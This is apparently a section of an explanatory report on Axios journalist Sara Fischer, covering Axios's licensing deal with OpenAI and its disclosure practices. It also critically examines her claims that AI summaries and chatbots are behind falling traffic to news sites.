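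Critics have objected to the deal from the start. Engadget's *Axios partners with OpenAI, forgetting the scorpion stung the frog* compared Axios to the frog in the fable, which carries a scorpion across a river and is stung. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, told CJR that such a deal helps the publisher that signs it "but no one else". Each newsroom may be better off signing than suing, but newsrooms as a group lose the chance to bargain for payment for all of them. VandeHei agrees that the industry needs a wider system of compensation and hopes Congress or the courts will provide one.

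Wilkins (2026), in *Axios Partners With OpenAI to "Automate" Local Journalism*, calls the arrangement a major conflict of interest, because Axios regularly covers OpenAI. This criticism bears most directly on Fischer, who covers OpenAI as a buyer of journalism while it buys journalism from her employer. Her CNN contract raises a similar problem, but she agreed to that one herself. CJR's account of the OpenAI negotiations involves VandeHei, his chief operating officer Allison Murphy, and OpenAI executives, and gives Fischer no part in them. (CNN, for its part, had sued the AI search company Perplexity by June 2026, so one of the companies that pay her was taking money from an AI developer while the other was fighting one in court.)

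### What readers learn from the disclosure

At the end of its July 2026 story on the AJP grant, Axios discloses a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI. It says OpenAI can access part of Axios's story archives, helps fund its launch in several cities and provides some AI tools. The note ends, "Axios has editorial independence." It does not mention training, the amount of money or the length of the contract.

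The last sentence is an assurance from Axios, not a term of the contract. VandeHei told CJR that the agreement is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. He said readers could judge whether the coverage favoured OpenAI. But they can only do so if they know about the money, and Axios leaves the disclosure off most of its OpenAI stories, except those about media deals, such as Fischer's licensing stories. A reader who follows OpenAI only through Axios's technology coverage might never see it. An Axios employee told CJR anonymously that the lack of transparency had made some reporters uneasy.

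As with Fischer's CNN contract, a disclosure alerts readers to a possible bias but can't show whether the money changed a story or led an editor to drop one. To judge that, readers have to look at the coverage. Axios has reported on allegations that ChatGPT played a part in teenagers' suicides, and its reporters in cities where OpenAI pays the startup costs have covered local fights over data centres. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI does not control what Axios publishes, though it doesn't rule out slightly gentler treatment. The AJP story, for instance, gives the credits for 2023 and 2026 but doesn't mention that they fell by $2 million. The omission might be a favour to OpenAI, but a reporter with a short word limit could easily have made it anyway.

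In her October 2024 story about Meta and Reuters, Fischer wrote that OpenAI had "taken the lead" on news deals. VandeHei has said that Axios and OpenAI spent six months working out their agreement before January 2025, so the two companies were probably already negotiating when she wrote that. The story had no disclosure, and there is no sign that she knew about the talks. Her judgement was reasonable regardless of the deal, since OpenAI had signed more publishers than its rivals, and Axios had used almost the same words about OpenAI in July 2023, months before VandeHei began talking to AI companies.

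### Selling feeds to AI systems

Axios is now also trying to sell its journalism to businesses that use AI. In September 2026 it prepared to launch Axios Direct, which delivers its reporting as data feeds for AI models and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Peterson (2026) reports in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents* that the company plans three feeds, each for a different kind of customer. The first is for investment firms, which might trade on the news. Jacquelyn Cameron, Axios's chief revenue officer, compared it to the terminals through which Bloomberg sells fast financial news, but without the physical terminal.

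Some people already have AI agents read newsletters for them. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents*, describes a public relations consultant in San Diego whose agent sends her a morning briefing drawn from the newsletters she follows, with links to the originals. An agent may leave out the ads, which is a problem for a company that sells newsletter sponsorships. The company can avoid this problem by charging customers directly for a feed.

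Like the OpenAI agreement, Axios Direct was a decision by Axios's management, but it gives Fischer's employer another stake in the market she covers. Its pricing differs from both kinds of deal she has reported on. Each investment firm will pay an annual fee based on its size and the value of the assets it manages, so a large fund will pay more than a small one even if their agents read the same stories.

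## Reporting on what AI does to news sites

Licensing money matters more to publishers when their sites are losing visitors. News sites and search engines have long relied on an exchange that needed no contract. A site lets a search engine index its pages, and the search engine shows a headline and a line or two of text in its results, where it also sells ads. Some searchers click through to the site, which shows them its own ads or tries to sell them a subscription. AI-written answers also draw on the site's pages, but they give readers less reason to click.

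In *Link economy breaks*, the lead item of Media Trends on 22 September, Fischer (2026) calls the link economy "the bargain that built the internet" and argues that generative AI has upended it. She writes that publishers need a new business model and that "time is running out". Three days earlier, Flynn and Fischer (2026) had published a version for paying members, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, which blamed the change for layoffs and consolidation in the industry.

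### The traffic figures

Most of the figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic by modelling from samples and from sites that share their own data. American visits to roughly 100 top news sites fell to 47.6 million, but the newsletter is inconsistent about the date of the low and the size of the peak. Its text puts the low in July 2026, after peaks above 70 million in 2024, while its chart caption puts the low in August 2026, after a peak of about 68 million in November 2024. The decline is similar either way, at least 32% by the text's numbers and 30% by the caption's.

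Search engines were still sending these sites more than 10 million visits a month. Chatbots sent more than 150,000, up from almost none in 2023. Direct traffic, from people who type in a site's address or use a bookmark, fell by 25%. Apart from chatbots, the only sources that grew were email, affiliate links (which earn a commission for whoever sends the reader) and paid search (ads that publishers buy in search results).

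Visits from paid search rose 160% from 2023, but they are expensive. The hundred largest media publishers spent an estimated $113 million on paid search in July 2026 and got 23.7 million visits, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that took the spending figure from Adweek. That is almost $4.80 a visit, about 50% more than three years earlier. A site funded by advertising is unlikely to earn that back from one visit, so Fischer reasonably treats paid search as a short-term fix.

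Her other figures come from Chartbeat, which tracks reader behavior on more than 2,500 media sites. In July 2026, 40.3% of desktop visits involved no scrolling, up from 35.9% two years earlier. The share rose by about as much on phones and by more on tablets. The point by which half of visitors have left a page moved 28% closer to the top on desktop and 27% closer on mobile. Average engaged time, roughly the time a visitor is active on a page, fell from 26.7 seconds in 2024 to 24.3 seconds in the first half of 2026. Fischer writes that 40% of desktop visitors are "no longer scrolling web pages at all", which makes the behavior sound newer than it is, since the figure was already 36% in 2024.

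### How many lost visits chatbots replace

Fischer does not say what the 47.6 million measures, but it is probably the average number of monthly visits per site. Tobitt (2026), in *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third in two years*, also used Similarweb data and reported that the New York Times alone had 406.3 million visits in July 2026, so Fischer's figure cannot be a monthly total for 100 sites. Tobitt's 50 biggest news sites had 3.1 billion visits between them, an average of 62 million each. Adding 50 smaller sites would pull that average down towards Fischer's number.

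The referral chart seems to use the same scale. Its 150,000 visits from chatbots are about 0.3% of 47.6 million, close to the 0.4% average Tobitt gives for generative AI. If the 150,000 were a total for all 100 sites, the share would be about a hundred times smaller.

On that reading, the average site lost 20.4 million monthly visits between November 2024 and August 2026, and chatbots replaced about 0.7% of them. That figure is slightly too high, because it counts all chatbot visits as new when chatbots were already sending some readers by November 2024. Fischer's statement that AI referrals are "far too small" to offset the losses holds under any version of her numbers.

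### How much of the fall AI caused

Her explanation for the losses is harder to establish. The US presidential election was in November 2024, so traffic was likely to fall from that month's peak whatever Google did. Press Gazette's *Top 50 news websites in the US* (2025) recorded a 45.7% rise in visits to the Associated Press that month. In December, visits fell 22.5% at CNN and 29.4% at USA Today. AI does not plausibly explain drops that sudden. Fischer's item does not mention the election.

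In March 2026, Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, which PPC Land credits to Fischer, reported that page views from Google Search had fallen 34% in a year but that overall web traffic "isn't plummeting". Weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell 6% between 2024 and 2025, which the story called normal and attributed partly to the lack of an election. In September, Fischer wrote that traffic to American news sites was "plummeting". Both could be true, because Chartbeat's figure covers many kinds of publishers around the world, while Similarweb's covers big American news sites. But the members' version of the September story links the words "Traffic to news sites" to the March story, which has nearly the opposite emphasis.

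Tobitt's 50 sites had 4 billion visits in July 2023, 4.9 billion in July 2024 and 3.1 billion in July 2026. Visits fell 37% from July 2024, but that was an unusual month in an election year, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the race. Comparing 2026 with 2023 avoids the election and gives a fall of only about 22%. That probably understates the damage, because Tobitt chose the sites that were biggest in 2026 and so may have left out some that had shrunk the most.

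Search visits fell by 42% from 2024, only slightly faster than other visits, and search's average share of traffic slipped from 32% to 30%. If Google's AI summaries were the main cause, search visits should have fallen much faster than the rest. Lost search visits account for a little over a third of the total loss. Some of the remaining loss may well come from people who used to open a news site and now ask ChatGPT, but none of these figures measures that.

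Publishers were also in trouble before AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary links. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) reported that visits from Facebook and X had collapsed over the previous year. That was seven months before Google gave AI Overviews to all American users. Fischer describes 2024 as a peak "before the digital tides started turning on publishers", but traffic from social media had already fallen by then. The election may have hidden the loss for a year.

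There is better evidence that AI summaries reduce clicks. *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that Google users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits with one. This does not prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that a sentence or two can answer. Columbia Journalism Review cites Similarweb's finding that the share of news searches with no click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, which means the share that led to a click fell by almost 30%.

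The most careful estimate, from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), is that Google's AI Overviews cut English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5%. Google introduced the summaries in stages, so the paper could compare English articles with the same articles in German and French. A burst of interest in a subject should raise traffic in all three languages, while a summary available only to English readers should affect only the English article. AI Overviews may hurt news sites more than an encyclopedia, and the estimate leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of using Google. But the effect on news sites would have to be about eight times as large to explain the whole 42% fall in their search visits. AI has probably reduced those visits, perhaps by a lot, but Fischer's figures don't show that it is the main reason traffic fell by 30%.

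Fischer's boss, VandeHei (2026), makes a stronger claim than she does. In *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, he wrote of "the total collapse of Google Search traffic" and said Google had "basically stopped" sending people to websites, including Axios's own. As a general claim, this is an exaggeration, because Fischer's charts show that search still supplies more than a fifth of visits to the big news sites, and Tobitt found that search traffic to Substack had grown by almost 300% in three years.

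Jill Nicholson, Chartbeat's chief marketing officer, offered the most hopeful reading in Fischer's item. Nicholson suggested that people may scroll less partly because more of them now arrive through direct channels, such as newsletters, which attract loyal readers. Traffic could have shifted this way despite the 25% fall in direct visits, because Similarweb counts email separately, and email visits grew. Direct visits can also become a larger share of a site's traffic while falling in number, if other visits fall faster. Tobitt found that their share had risen at 11 of the 20 biggest sites. But this shift would be a weak reason for optimism, because a site with a more loyal audience still has a problem if that audience is shrinking. Loyal readers would also probably spend more time on a page, but the average time has fallen.

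### Her advice to publishers

In the March story, Fischer reported that small publishers had lost 60% of their search referrals in two years, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22%. She concluded that small publishers could no longer rely on search and "must focus on building stronger direct relationships and brand recognition". That conclusion is her own judgement, though it fits the data. But size is only a rough measure of how well known and trusted a publisher is. And if Chartbeat sorted publishers by their current traffic, some of the small ones are small because they lost search visitors. The advice also describes Axios, which reaches much of its audience by email.

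Fischer also thought news sites should offer more than breaking stories and small updates. News sites get more page views from AI platforms than other sites do, but readers who arrive that way engage less with each article. She took this to mean that people use the links to check a fact or get context. Sites with health advice or gardening tips do better per article, and she wanted news publishers to be useful in a similar way.

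### AI in newsrooms

Fischer has said less about how journalists should use AI themselves. She discussed it on the business podcast Making Media, some time after the summer of 2022. The outline of the episode, Colossus' *A Media Briefing with Sara Fischer*, includes the producers' headings "Why media companies should start experimenting with A.I." and "Why brand trust will be crucial in the era of A.I.-powered commerce". By the outline's timings, she and the hosts spent just under three minutes on experimenting and about two on trust.

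Fischer made a more specific but modest suggestion on The Rebooting Show in January 2025, that reporters use bots to sift through the platforms' rules. The bots do reading that most reporters would skip, but the reporter still has to recognise a story in it.

Fischer discussed trusted brands again in July 2026, on a podcast about advertising technology. According to the producers' summary, Basis' *Understanding the Next Era of Media* (2026), she talked about why they still matter and how AI is changing the economics of journalism.

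AI has not always been Fischer's main concern, even recently. In *What we learned about media in 2025*, a podcast episode published that December, Morrissey (2025) asked her to name the year's biggest media story. She chose the declining independence of the federal agencies that regulate the industry, although Morrissey had already listed AI among the pressures on news organisations. She described AI as a subject that a colleague, apparently the technology reporter Ina Fried, helps cover.

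### AI safety and catastrophic risk

Fischer does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety. A web search for her name with AI safety, existential risk and superintelligence found no statement by her, though one search could easily miss a passing remark on a podcast or in a members' newsletter. Her warning that "time is running out" is about publishers' income, not the dangers of AI in general.
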